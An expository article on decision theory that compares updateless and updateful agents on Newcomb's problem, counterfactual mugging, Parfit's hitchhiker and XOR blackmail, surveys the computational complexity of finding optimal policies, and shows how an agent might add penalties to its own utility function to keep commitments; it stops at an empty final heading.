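# Changing one's utility function instead of computing the best policy in advance

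## Policies, commitments and changed preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. The agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Normally the agent looks for the best action under a fixed utility function. In utility rewriting, the agent makes a lasting change to its own utility function so that it will later choose differently. For example, a woman who knows that she will one day want to back out of a promise might work on herself until she dislikes breaking promises. When the day comes, she keeps her word because by then she prefers to.

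An agent may have reason to change its utility function because other people respond to what it is going to do, or would do, and it can benefit from being disposed to accept a loss at the right moment. A complete plan made in advance would cover all such moments, but working it out can take far more computation than any real agent has. A changed preference might secure a good part of the benefit with less computation.

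### Choosing before and after observation

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it has observed anything. A history is a sequence of observations that the agent may have received by the time it acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including the many that will never occur. "Take the umbrella if it is raining, leave it if it is dry" is a policy for an agent with two histories. To find the expected utility of a policy, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its prior probability under that policy and adds up the results:

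EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

Here π is the policy, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o | π) is the prior probability of o if the agent follows π. The policy with the highest EU is ex ante optimal, meaning best in expectation before the agent observes anything.

An updateless agent follows the ex ante optimal policy, even when doing so lowers its expected utility given what it has observed. An updateful agent decides separately in each situation, updating its beliefs on the history h it has observed and choosing the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(o | a, h) · U(o). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) start from a general formula of this kind and treat the rival theories of choice as different interpretations of what is probable "if" the agent does a. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action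 would cause. Under evidential decision theory, it treats the action as news and evaluates how good that news would be.

The kind of agent makes no difference in the umbrella problem, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes the same claim about all normal problems. It matters when there is a predictor, a person or system whose behaviour depends on what the agent will do, or would do in other situations. The probability of an outcome then depends on the agent's whole policy, so an action the agent would take in a history it never reaches can make it richer or poorer in the history it does reach.

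The oldest example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a clear box holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor need not be very accurate. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out a version with 75% accuracy, in which taking one box is worth $750,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $251,000. They describe an agent taking the ex ante perspective as one that asks what it would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, real or hypothetical, and they trace the idea to the philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham. They add that, on a causal reading, the answer depends on which earlier time one picks. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's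 DNA at birth, a causal reasoner asked at any time after birth will still want to take both boxes.

### Three problems with numbers

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10. On heads it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the ex ante optimal policy is to pay. But if the coin lands tails, an updateful agent knows it can no longer get the $100, so it keeps its $10. The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which uses stakes of $100 and $10,000, so that paying has an ex ante value of $4,950. Nesov points out that an agent with advance warning could sign a contract that penalizes refusal, but he rules this out by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

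In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take the agent to town only if she expects to receive $10,000 on arrival, and she has no way to enforce payment. A policy of paying is better for the agent, since losing $10,000 is better than dying. But once in town, an updateful agent would have no reason to pay, because it is already safe. The driver foresees this and leaves without it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is $1,000, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. The expected loss is then $10,990 for an agent that pays and $990,000 for one that does not.

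*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced XOR blackmail, a case in which an updateless agent doesn't pay, unlike in the previous two. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. An honest predictor who wants money finds out whether the house has termites, and sends the owner a letter if and only if either the house has termites or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100, but not both (XOR is the logical term for this kind of condition).

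Take an owner whose policy is to pay. If the house is clean, which has probability 99%, the letter comes and she loses $100. If it has termites no letter comes and she loses $10,000. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when she does have termites, and her expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. The payments never removed a single termite. Yet an updateful agent that reasons evidentially pays, because with the letter in hand, paying would be excellent news about the house. (Yudkowsky, in *Termite dilemma*, objects to the name, since this is not what people normally mean by blackmail.)

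By the ex ante standard, a causal reasoner is right to refuse the letter-writer but wrong to pay nothing to the driver or the coin-tosser. An evidential reasoner who has updated gets all three cases wrong.

Writers disagree about whether ending up with less money in these problems is a failure of rationality. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million before it chooses. He holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though nearly everyone who does so ends up with $1,000 and nearly everyone who does not ends up with a million. On his view, the rational choice can differ from the habit that makes people rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor who responds to actions punishes two-boxing rather than rationality, and that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational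 to act as though one had. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a middle position. It recommends the same actions as Yudkowsky and Soares but justifies them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory. The disagreement matters little for utility rewriting, because a causal reasoner with enough warning would also want to become a payer before meeting the driver, which is enough motive to rewrite its utility function.

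### Updateless decision theory

The idea of building an agent around the ex ante standard took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, where Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. Dai's agent is an algorithm S that takes an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. It models the world as a program, or a weighted range of possible programs, in which S appears as a subroutine. For each possible Y, it works out how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the best result on average. It never deletes the programs that X seems to rule out, so in counterfactual mugging the program for the other side of the coin stays in the calculation, and the agent pays.

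The agent still uses evidence, because its observations determine which part of its policy applies. Dai gives the example of an agent that must predict each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. After any sequence of draws, the best output is the share of red balls among those that remain, which is the ordinary Bayesian answer. The agent gives this answer because that response to that sequence scores best across all the orders in which the balls might come out.

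The flaw in Dai's first version, now called UDT1 or UDT1.0, was that it chose the best action for the input it had received instead of choosing actions for all possible inputs together. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the coin lands heads, a UDT1.0 agent has to guess what it would have chosen on tails. Let p be the probability it gives to having chosen $10 on tails. Choosing $10 is then worth 10p and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − p), so the agent takes $10 if p is above two thirds. On tails it may reason in the same way, in which case its guess is correct and it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

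Dai published a fix, UDT1.1, on 19 February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. UDT1.1 compares whole policies. In the coin example there are four: $10 on both sides, $20 on both sides, and two mixed policies that earn nothing. The agent picks $20 on both sides. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, compares the two versions formally. UDT1 takes an input and searches for the best output, while UDT1.1 searches for the best mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, then looks up the output it needs. McAllister remarks that an agent which remembers the mapping never has to calculate an expected utility again.

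The search for the best policy must use the prior. An agent that first conditions on what it has seen, and only then selects a policy, gets none of the advantage, which is why *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". For example, someone who has already seen tails and then chooses the best policy for a world where the coin landed tails will choose to keep the $10.

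### Why an ideal updateless agent has no use for a rewrite

Let π* be the ex ante optimal policy under an agent's original utility function U, and suppose the agent considers replacing U with a modified function. The actions it would take in each history after the change also form a policy, π′. The agent judges the change by U, because U is its utility function when it decides. No policy has higher expected utility under U than π*, so EU(π′) can at most equal EU(π*).

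By the same reasoning, an agent that follows π* doesn't need contracts, penalties or deliberately removed options. These help an agent only by changing what it will do in some history, and π* already includes any such change worth making. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about their own theory, a close relative of Dai's. Its followers act as they would ideally have precommitted to act, without the foresight and expense that real precommitments require. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove related theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. For an agent that takes into account how its next action determines its future policy, they show that some optimal policy involves no self-modification. They also prove the stronger result that all optimal policies are essentially free of self-modification.

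Such an agent can easily end up worse off after rewriting its utility function. For example, an agent that comes to enjoy handing over money whenever a predictor asks for it gains $45 in counterfactual mugging but loses an extra $99 in XOR blackmail, as measured by its original utility function. This happens because the new preference applies to both requests, whereas the policy π* specifies a response to each request separately.

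An updateful agent is different because its future choices are not the ones it would now pick. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that causal decision theory itself advises agents to stop using it in future dilemmas if they can. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a limit of this advice with a blackmailer who works from an agent's original source code. A causal reasoner sees that nothing it does to itself now can affect what that earlier code would do, so it does not change, and the blackmailer profits.

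The argument from π* has an exception, because it assumes that the world responds only to the agent's policy, and others may respond to the utility function itself. If a patron gives $1,000 to everyone who loves opera, whether or not they ever go, an agent can get the money by coming to love opera but not by changing its behaviour alone. Yudkowsky and Soares call problems unfair when they reward or punish a decision procedure directly, and give the example of a predictor who favours agents that always choose the alphabetically first action. For updateless theories, Arbital limits fair problems to those where the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any kind of input. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" case, in which a powerful being destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. In a more ordinary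 case, a lender who cannot forecast what an applicant will do may still have a fair idea of what she cares about, and lend on that basis.

Apart from such cases, the argument assumes that the agent already has π*. A commenter on Dai's first post described the ideal as a giant lookup table, which the agent's creator would fill in with the best output for every input, given enough time and computing power. Nobody has enough of either, because the number of possible policies grows very rapidly with the number of histories. This leaves open what an agent should do when it cannot compute the policy but still meets drivers, lenders and letter-writers who respond to what it would do.

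## How much computation the best policy takes

### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent acts n times and receives one observation between each action and the next. At each step it has |A| actions to choose from and |O| observations it might receive. Before its first action it has observed nothing, so there is a single, empty history. There are |O| possible histories before the second action, |O|² before the third, and |O|^(n−1) before the last. Braziunas (2003), in *POMDP solution methods*, adds these up to get the number of histories in which the agent may have to act:

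1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(n−1) = (|O|^n − 1) / (|O| − 1)

A policy picks one of |A| actions for every one of these histories, so the number of policies is

|A|^((|O|^n − 1) / (|O| − 1))

There are roughly |O|^n histories and |A|^(|O|^n) policies. The histories leave out the agent's past actions, because a policy without randomness already determines them.

With two actions, two observations and n steps, there are exactly 2^(2^n − 1) policies. Each further step squares the number and then doubles it. The last column below assumes a machine that evaluates a billion policies per second.

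| Steps | Histories | Policies | Time to evaluate them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | under a microsecond |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 | about 290 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 | about 3 × 10^291 years |

A billion evaluations per second is a generous assumption, because to find the expected utility of a single policy over ten steps, the agent may have to add up 1,024 terms, one for each complete sequence of observations.

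Storing a policy is much easier than finding the best one. With ten steps, the agent needs a table of 1,023 one-bit entries, or about 128 bytes. Storage becomes a problem as the number of steps grows. With forty steps, the table has about a trillion entries.

### Working backwards

Agents can often find the best policy without trying them all. Suppose a farmer sows one of two crops, learns whether the spring is wet or dry, and then decides whether to irrigate. By the formula she has eight policies, since each one specifies a crop, whether to irrigate in a wet spring, and whether to irrigate in a dry one. But she can work out whether irrigating is better for each of the four combinations of crop and spring, and record the better choice and its value. She then uses these values to compare the two crops.

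This method is backward induction. Let r be a record of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and V(r) the expected utility of continuing as well as possible from there. For a complete record, V is just the utility of the outcome. For any earlier one,

V(r) = max over a of Σ P(o | r, a) · V(r, a, o)

where the sum runs over the observations o that may follow action a. The agent starts with the complete records and works back to the beginning. Each step adds one action and one observation to the record, so there are (|A||O|)^n complete records if we count a last observation after the final action. With two actions and two observations that makes 1,024 records at five steps and about a million at ten, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

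The method assumes that each observation depends only on chance and on what the agent has already done and observed. Under this assumption, what the farmer would do in a wet spring makes no difference to her harvest in a dry one, so she can plan for each separately. This is also why updateful and updateless agents choose alike in such problems. The best plan for a dry spring is the same whether she works it out in advance or waits until the ground is dry.

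Predictors break the assumption. In counterfactual mugging, an agent working backwards starts with the history in which the coin landed tails. Paying there costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so the agent chooses to refuse. When it then considers heads, it gets nothing, because the predictor has foreseen the refusal. Backward induction therefore arrives at a policy worth $0, although a policy of paying is worth $45. The agent's mistake was to decide what to do on tails without considering heads.

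In the formula, P(o | r, a) must become P(o | r, π), where π is the agent's entire policy. The agent then can't compute V for any record until it has decided what it would do at every other record. If a predictor considers four histories and the agent has two possible actions in each, there are 16 combinations of actions, and the predictor can assign a different payoff to each.

In the worst case, the environment rewards exactly one policy. For example, a predictor might pay $1,000,000 to an agent whose policy has the right action in all 1,023 histories, and nothing to any other agent. A policy with 1,022 right actions then earns the same as a policy with none, so evaluating a wrong policy gives no hint about which one to try next. If the agent can learn about the predictor only by evaluating policies one at a time, it should expect to evaluate about half of them before finding the right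 one.

The search in this example is hard when the agent's prior determines which policy wins without making it obvious, for instance because the predictor derives the winning policy from a long calculation. If the agent has no idea which policy wins, every policy has the same tiny chance, so all of them are ex ante optimal and there is nothing to search for. Such environments can also be too large to describe. One that gives each policy its own unrelated payoff takes as many numbers to write down as there are policies, and at ten steps no agent could store them all.

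### Hard problems without a predictor

The number of policies limits how quickly one can find the best policy by trying them all. To find out whether a cleverer method could be much faster, complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. They turn the search for the best policy into a yes-or-no question by asking whether any policy reaches a given expected utility.

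P is the class of such questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. For questions in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In NEXP, even checking a solution may take exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Most theorists believe the same is true of NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

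A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent acting in a changing world whose state it can't observe directly, such as a doctor who treats a disease based on test results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is P-complete if the agent can observe the state and NP-complete if it observes nothing.

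Backward induction solves a POMDP, which has no predictor, but the problem can still be hard when the time is measured against the length of its description. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, distinguish between games described by their full tree of possible moves and games described by compact rules, as most card games are. Backward induction takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree. The description of a POMDP is more like a set of compact rules, since it lists states, actions and probabilities, and a short list can generate an enormous tree.

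In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), as in updateless choice, the agent wants a rule from histories to actions that is best in expectation. But nothing in a POMDP responds to what the agent would do in other histories, and an updateful agent has to look ahead through the same tree of possible histories to choose its first action well. So updatelessness doesn't add to the computation a POMDP requires.

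Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also have a result that bears on the idea of a giant lookup table filled in by the agent's creator. They show that, most likely, no agent limited to polynomial memory and polynomial time for its calculations along the way can carry out an optimal POMDP policy. This holds even if someone does an unlimited amount of computation for it beforehand, because the agent can use only the results that fit in its memory.

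Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP with no limit on the number of steps, whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward. This holds even if the agent discounts later rewards, but the discounted result concerns only exact answers. If rewards are bounded, a discounting agent can get as close to the optimum as it likes by planning for enough steps, because the rewards after those steps are worth very little.

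### Teams that cannot talk

Work on teams comes closer to the difficulty that predictors create. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, consider two people with a common goal who can't communicate. Each observes something different and chooses an action using a rule they agreed on beforehand. The team's loss depends on both observations and both actions. Finding the best pair of rules is NP-hard, even if each person has only two actions and every loss is 0 or 1. The problem would be trivial if one person could see both observations and choose both actions.

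Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the difference between two standards. A pair of rules is person-by-person optimal if neither member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. It is team optimal if no other pair does better. Person-by-person optimal rules are comparatively easy to find, but there is no simple test of whether they are also team optimal.

An updateless agent can think of itself as a team with one member for each history. The members share its utility function but can't consult each other. Such a team can fail to coordinate, as UDT1.0 did when it had to choose between $10 and $20 for each side of a coin. Choosing $10 for both sides is person-by-person optimal, since changing the choice for only one side earns nothing, but choosing $20 for both pays twice as much.

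A predictor can turn any team problem of this sort into a problem for a single agent. The predictor draws a pair of observations, shows the agent the first member's observation, and works out what the agent would do if it saw the second member's. It then gives the agent the loss the team would have incurred from those two actions. The agent's best policy contains the best rule for each member, so finding it must also be NP-hard, even though the predictor never looks at more than two histories at once.

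Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest letting members of a real team exchange messages even where good enough rules exist without them, because a few redundant messages can greatly reduce the planning needed. This isn't possible across histories, since the agent that saw tails can't send a message to the one that would have seen heads.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the problem to teams that act over many steps, such as robots playing football with poor radio contact. They found that it is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states of the world. It is therefore provably intractable in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP.

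The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a square board so that neighbouring tiles always match. Two agents each learn the position of one randomly chosen square, bit by bit, and must name a tile for it without knowing which square the other was given. If their answers don't fit together, they may lose points, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to agree on a correct tiling of the whole board beforehand. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, a position takes only 20 bits to transmit, but the agents need an answer ready for more than a million squares.

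A predictor could do the same to a single agent by asking it about one square and working out what it would have answered about another. Bernstein and colleagues' model has no predictors, and both of its agents actually act. But in both cases the answers must be consistent across situations, and a short set of rules can require consistency among exponentially many answers.

### Agents that forget

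The tiling result measures difficulty against a short description, so the difficulty could still come from the size of the tree. Research on games with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things it once knew, shows that forgetting makes the problem hard even when the entire tree is written out. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They also showed that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee itself a certain payoff is NP-hard.

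This is relevant to predictors because some may work by simulation. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who runs an AI agent in a simulation to test whether it will be trustworthy in the real world. The agent later acts in the real world without knowing what it did in the simulation, so one can treat the two runs as a single player that acts, forgets, and acts again.

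In a version of the absentminded driver problem, a driver comes to three junctions that look identical to him, and he can't remember how many he has passed. He gets a payoff of 6 if he drives straight on twice and then turns off, and nothing otherwise. He gets nothing if he always drives on or always turns off. If he drives on with probability c at each junction, his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c), which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is about 0.89. The count of policies without randomness leaves out every policy with a positive expected payoff in this problem.

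In general, expected utility in these games is a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can also be turned into such a game, so finding the ex ante optimal strategy is as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial, which is NP-hard. The problem stays NP-hard even when no path through the tree is longer than three moves and the player can't tell its decision points apart. Approximating the optimum is also hard unless NP equals ZPP, a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly on average. If the two classes differ, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game can always find a strategy whose expected utility is within a fraction ε of the payoff range from the optimum.

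The agent could settle for a stable strategy, meaning one in which each choice is best given all its other choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brings together what is known about how much computation this takes compared with finding the best strategy. For a single player, deciding whether any strategy reaches a target payoff is NP-complete if one allows a very small error, and probably harder still if one doesn't. But an agent can find an approximately stable strategy in polynomial time if it accepts moderate precision. This holds on a causal reading of "best given all its other choices", and also on an evidential one if the number of actions at each decision point is fixed. However, taking $10 on both sides of the coin is also stable, so an agent that saves computation this way risks ending up with half the money.

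The match with updateless choice isn't perfect. A predictor who reads faces, like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, runs no simulation. And a forgetful agent can pay the $10 on the grounds that it may be in the simulation, where paying will earn the real agent $100, whereas the updateless agent in counterfactual mugging pays even when certain that the coin landed tails and that it is not in a simulation.

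### Observations that nobody planned for

All of these results assume that the agent knows the problem it is solving, but usually it has to work out much of the problem first. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, paying is a better policy than refusing only if the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. To choose a policy, the agent needs to estimate the driver's accuracy, which may take a lot of thought. Other policies depend on harder estimates, such as how a country's willingness to fight affects the chance that anyone attacks it.

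When the agent finishes such a calculation, it learns the result and acts on it, as it would with any other observation. But a policy is a table of responses to events in the environment, such as a coin landing tails, and it has no row for "I have now calculated that the driver is right 60% of the time". An observation is plannable if the agent can write down a response to it in advance, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. The main examples of unplanned observations are the results of the agent's own long calculations.

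The agent could try adding rows for the results of its calculations. Suppose that each observation in the example with two actions now comes with the answer to one yes-or-no calculation, so there are four possible observations at each step instead of two. The number of policies rises from 128 to 2,097,152 at three steps, and from about 2.1 billion to about 4 × 10^102 at five steps. To choose among these policies, the agent has to estimate how well each would do, which takes further calculations whose results have no rows in the enlarged table. If the agent adds rows for those too, the table grows again and takes more calculations to fill in.

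It can't simply ignore the results either. For any function f(x, y) of a fact x and an action y, and any probabilities for x that don't depend on the agent,

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)]

An agent that chooses after learning x does at least as well as one that has to choose first. If a safe has two buttons and a calculation reveals which one opens it, an agent that does the calculation always gets in, while one that commits to a button beforehand gets in half the time. Predictors make early commitment worthwhile because they make the probabilities depend on the policy. But the agent has to calculate even to find out whether it is facing a predictor and which commitments would influence one.

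A real agent can therefore be updateless only about some things. It has to think before it commits to a plan, and what it learns while thinking affects that plan. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is even. An agent that computes the digit before making its plan will see no reason to pay if the digit is odd. To get the benefit, it would have had to choose its policy before computing the digit. A more modest aim is for the agent never to do worse than if it had fixed its action in advance on plannable observations alone. An algorithm called UDT1.01 was designed with this aim.

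### Ordinary problems

If P differs from NP, an NP-hardness result means that no method solves every problem of a certain kind quickly. We can't infer from it how many of those problems are difficult, or whether anyone is likely to meet one. Tsitsiklis and Athans raise this objection to their own results. They concede that average performance may matter more in practice, but note that it is difficult to analyse.

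Their paper also gives an example in which a little structure greatly reduces the computation. Two sensors each take a measurement and send one bit to a central station, which has to decide between two hypotheses. If each sensor has 20 possible measurements, there are 2^40 pairs of rules for choosing which bits to send, or about a trillion, and in general the problem is NP-complete. But suppose one sensor's measurement carries no information about the other's once we know which hypothesis is true. Then each sensor needs to consider only 21 rules, and the station can find the best pair by checking 441 pairs.

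With everyday predictors, an agent can often choose each of its answers separately. Suppose it will deal with ten lenders, each of whom cares only whether it would repay her. There are 1,024 combinations of answers, but the agent can compare the two possible answers for one lender at a time. The best policy is harder to compute when predictors respond to many histories together and their interests overlap, because changing an answer to please one predictor then changes the best answers to the others. Some researchers hope to avoid this difficulty by assuming that environments are "locally affine", which roughly means that the effects of small changes to a policy add up.

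Some games with imperfect recall can be solved in polynomial time. These include games of A-loss recall, in which everything a player forgets can be traced back to forgetting its own earlier actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this result to other games that can be converted into this form. Forgetting can even be useful. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) report that the first programs to reach superhuman level at no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified versions of the game in which the player forgets unimportant details of earlier play, which left more computing power for the details of the current situation.

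Another way to save effort is to search only among policies with short descriptions. Braziunas discusses policies that give the agent a small, fixed amount of memory. Even then, finding the best policy of a given size is NP-hard, so many researchers start with some policy and repeatedly make small improvements. This method can get stuck at a policy that is arbitrarily far from the best. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports that restricting a POMDP to small policies lowers the problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete, which is probably easier but still far from solvable in polynomial time in the worst case. Even calculating the expected reward of one small policy is hard. A modified utility function is also a short description of a policy, so an agent that searches for the best such function may face the same difficulty.

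If finding the best policy is NP-hard in some family of problems, and P differs from NP, then any method that always runs in polynomial time will sometimes miss the best policy, including methods that rewrite the agent's utility function. How much the agent loses as a result depends on whom it deals with. For example, a borrower may lose nothing if her lenders only want to know whether she repays her debts.

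## Designing a utility function that keeps a commitment

If lenders care only about whether a borrower will repay, she doesn't need to compute a full policy to see that she should repay. The difficulty is that once she has the money, repaying no longer benefits her. If she wants to change her preferences before then, she has to decide which act to dislike and how much.

### Calculating the penalty

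The agent starts by naming the history h in which it expects to be tempted and the action a* it wants to take there. It then works out how much it would gain, by its original utility function, from doing something else once it is in h:

G = max over a ≠ a* of E[U | a, h] − E[U | a*, h]

Here E[U | a, h] is the expected utility of action a given history h, as the agent's own decision theory calculates it. Finally, the agent chooses a penalty k larger than G and subtracts it from the utility of every outcome in which it departs from a* in h. Its modified utility function U′ is

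U′(o) = U(o) − k if the agent departs from a* in h, and U′(o) = U(o) otherwise.

The best alternative to a* used to score G higher than a* and now scores k − G lower. The agent is still updateful, but its best action in h is now a*.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails saves $10 by refusing to pay, so the penalty for refusing must be more than $10. With a penalty of $11, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth −$11. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent saves $10,000 by not paying, so the penalty must be more than $10,000.

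In XOR blackmail, the agent wants to discourage itself from paying. An evidential agent that has received the letter expects to lose $100 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses. Paying looks better by $9,900, so the penalty on paying has to be larger than that. A causal agent already prefers to refuse, so G is negative and the agent needs no penalty.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent able to change its utility function would give itself a penalty for taking both boxes, as Pruss points out in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (2015). Only a causal agent needs the penalty, because an evidential agent already takes one box. On a causal view, the clear box always adds $1,000, so any penalty larger than that will work if the agent adopts it before the predictor makes its prediction.

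| Problem | Act to penalize | Penalty for a causal agent | Penalty for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | refusing to pay | over $10 | over $10 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | leaving without paying | over $10,000 | over $10,000 |
| XOR blackmail | paying | none | over $9,900 |
| Newcomb's problem | taking both boxes | over $1,000 | none |

The size of the penalty needed depends on how much the agent would gain by breaking the commitment, not on how much the commitment is worth. A commitment to pay in counterfactual mugging is worth $45 in advance and requires a penalty of just over $10. With Nesov's larger stakes, it is worth $4,950 and requires a penalty of just over $100. The hitchhiker can set its penalty from the fare alone, without assigning a dollar value to its life. It needs the other numbers, such as the driver's accuracy, only to decide whether the commitment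 is worth making.

The modified utility function has to depend on what the agent did, because the agent can't get the same result by changing only how much it values money. After tails, an agent that refuses has $10 more than one that pays, so any utility function that depends only on final wealth, and increases with it, gives refusing a higher utility. Some decision theorists assign utility only to consequences, not acts, but they can still use the modified function by counting "having refused" as part of the consequence.

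### One rule for several problems

The table lists a separate penalty for each problem. A single penalty of $10,001 for refusing any predictor who asks for money would make a causal agent pay the coin-tosser and the driver, but it would also make the agent pay the letter-writer, whom it would otherwise have refused. A taste for handing money to predictors would have the same drawback.

A penalty for breaking promises does better with the letter, because the owner of the house has promised nothing and a causal agent in her position still refuses. The penalty also works for the hitchhiker, who can promise to pay the driver and then has to keep its word. It doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has promised nothing and so keeps its $10.

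Another possible rule is to penalize refusal only when agents that pay do better on average than agents that refuse. This rule gives the right answer in every case, but to apply it, the agent has to compare the two policies using its prior each time someone asks it for money. The agent adopted the penalty to avoid making this comparison.

### Penalties and rewards

For a choice between two actions, rewarding one has the same effect as penalizing the other. In counterfactual mugging, a bonus of $11 for paying would leave the agent $1 ahead, so it would pay. Penalties and rewards have different effects earlier, when the agent can still influence whether it will face the choice.

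Pruss models a commitment as a change to the utility function that lowers the utility of breaking the commitment and leaves the utility of keeping it unchanged. He argues that if keeping a commitment earned a bonus, we would have reason to promise things we would do anyway, like eating breakfast. With a bonus of $11 for every promise kept, a man could collect $11 each morning by promising to eat and another $11 by promising to brush his teeth, even though he would gain nothing by his original utility function.

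A bonus can also cause real losses. Suppose the hitchhiker gives itself a bonus of $10,001 for paying a driver $10,000. By its modified utility function, it then gains $1 each time a reliable driver rescues it, so it has a motive to walk back into the desert whenever the trip costs less than $1. Each rescue it didn't need leaves it $10,000 worse off by its original function.

An agent with a penalty has no such motive, since the best it can do is avoid the penalty, which it can do by making no promises. But it may become too cautious. If there is a 2% chance that something will prevent it from paying, a penalty of $10,001 makes the promise look about $200 worse than it is, so the agent may turn down an offer worth taking.

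Pruss then imagines an agent that can lower its utility function in any way it likes but can never raise it. Lowering it by the same amount everywhere would change none of the agent's choices, but lowering it only for certain outcomes can protect the agent from a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to give in. Suppose the blackmailer wants $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost the agent $5,000 if it came out. Giving in is better by $4,000, so the agent adds a penalty of $4,500 for doing so. Under the modified function, it would lose $5,500 by giving in and $5,000 by refusing. The blackmailer foresees that the agent will refuse, so he doesn't threaten it.

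Pruss doubts that adopting a policy of refusal would work as well. An agent that can drop its policy will do so once someone blackmails it, and a good predictor knows this. An agent that can only lower its utility function cannot gain by backing out. It could make itself give in by lowering the utility of refusing from −$5,000 to −$6,000, but it would then lose $5,500 instead of $5,000. It would prefer to remove the penalty for giving in, but it can't, because that would mean raising its utility function.

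According to Pruss, the agent could impose the penalty on itself by making a promise, or by building a robot that painfully zaps it if it gives in. The robot makes giving in more painful without changing the agent's utility function. In a reply to a comment, Pruss says he thinks a broken commitment makes a person's life go worse in itself, even if the person doesn't feel bad about it, so on his view the penalty is a real harm. If we instead judge the change by the agent's original utility function, the penalty matters only because of the choices it leads to, and an agent that always keeps its commitment never incurs it.

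### Caring about what did not happen

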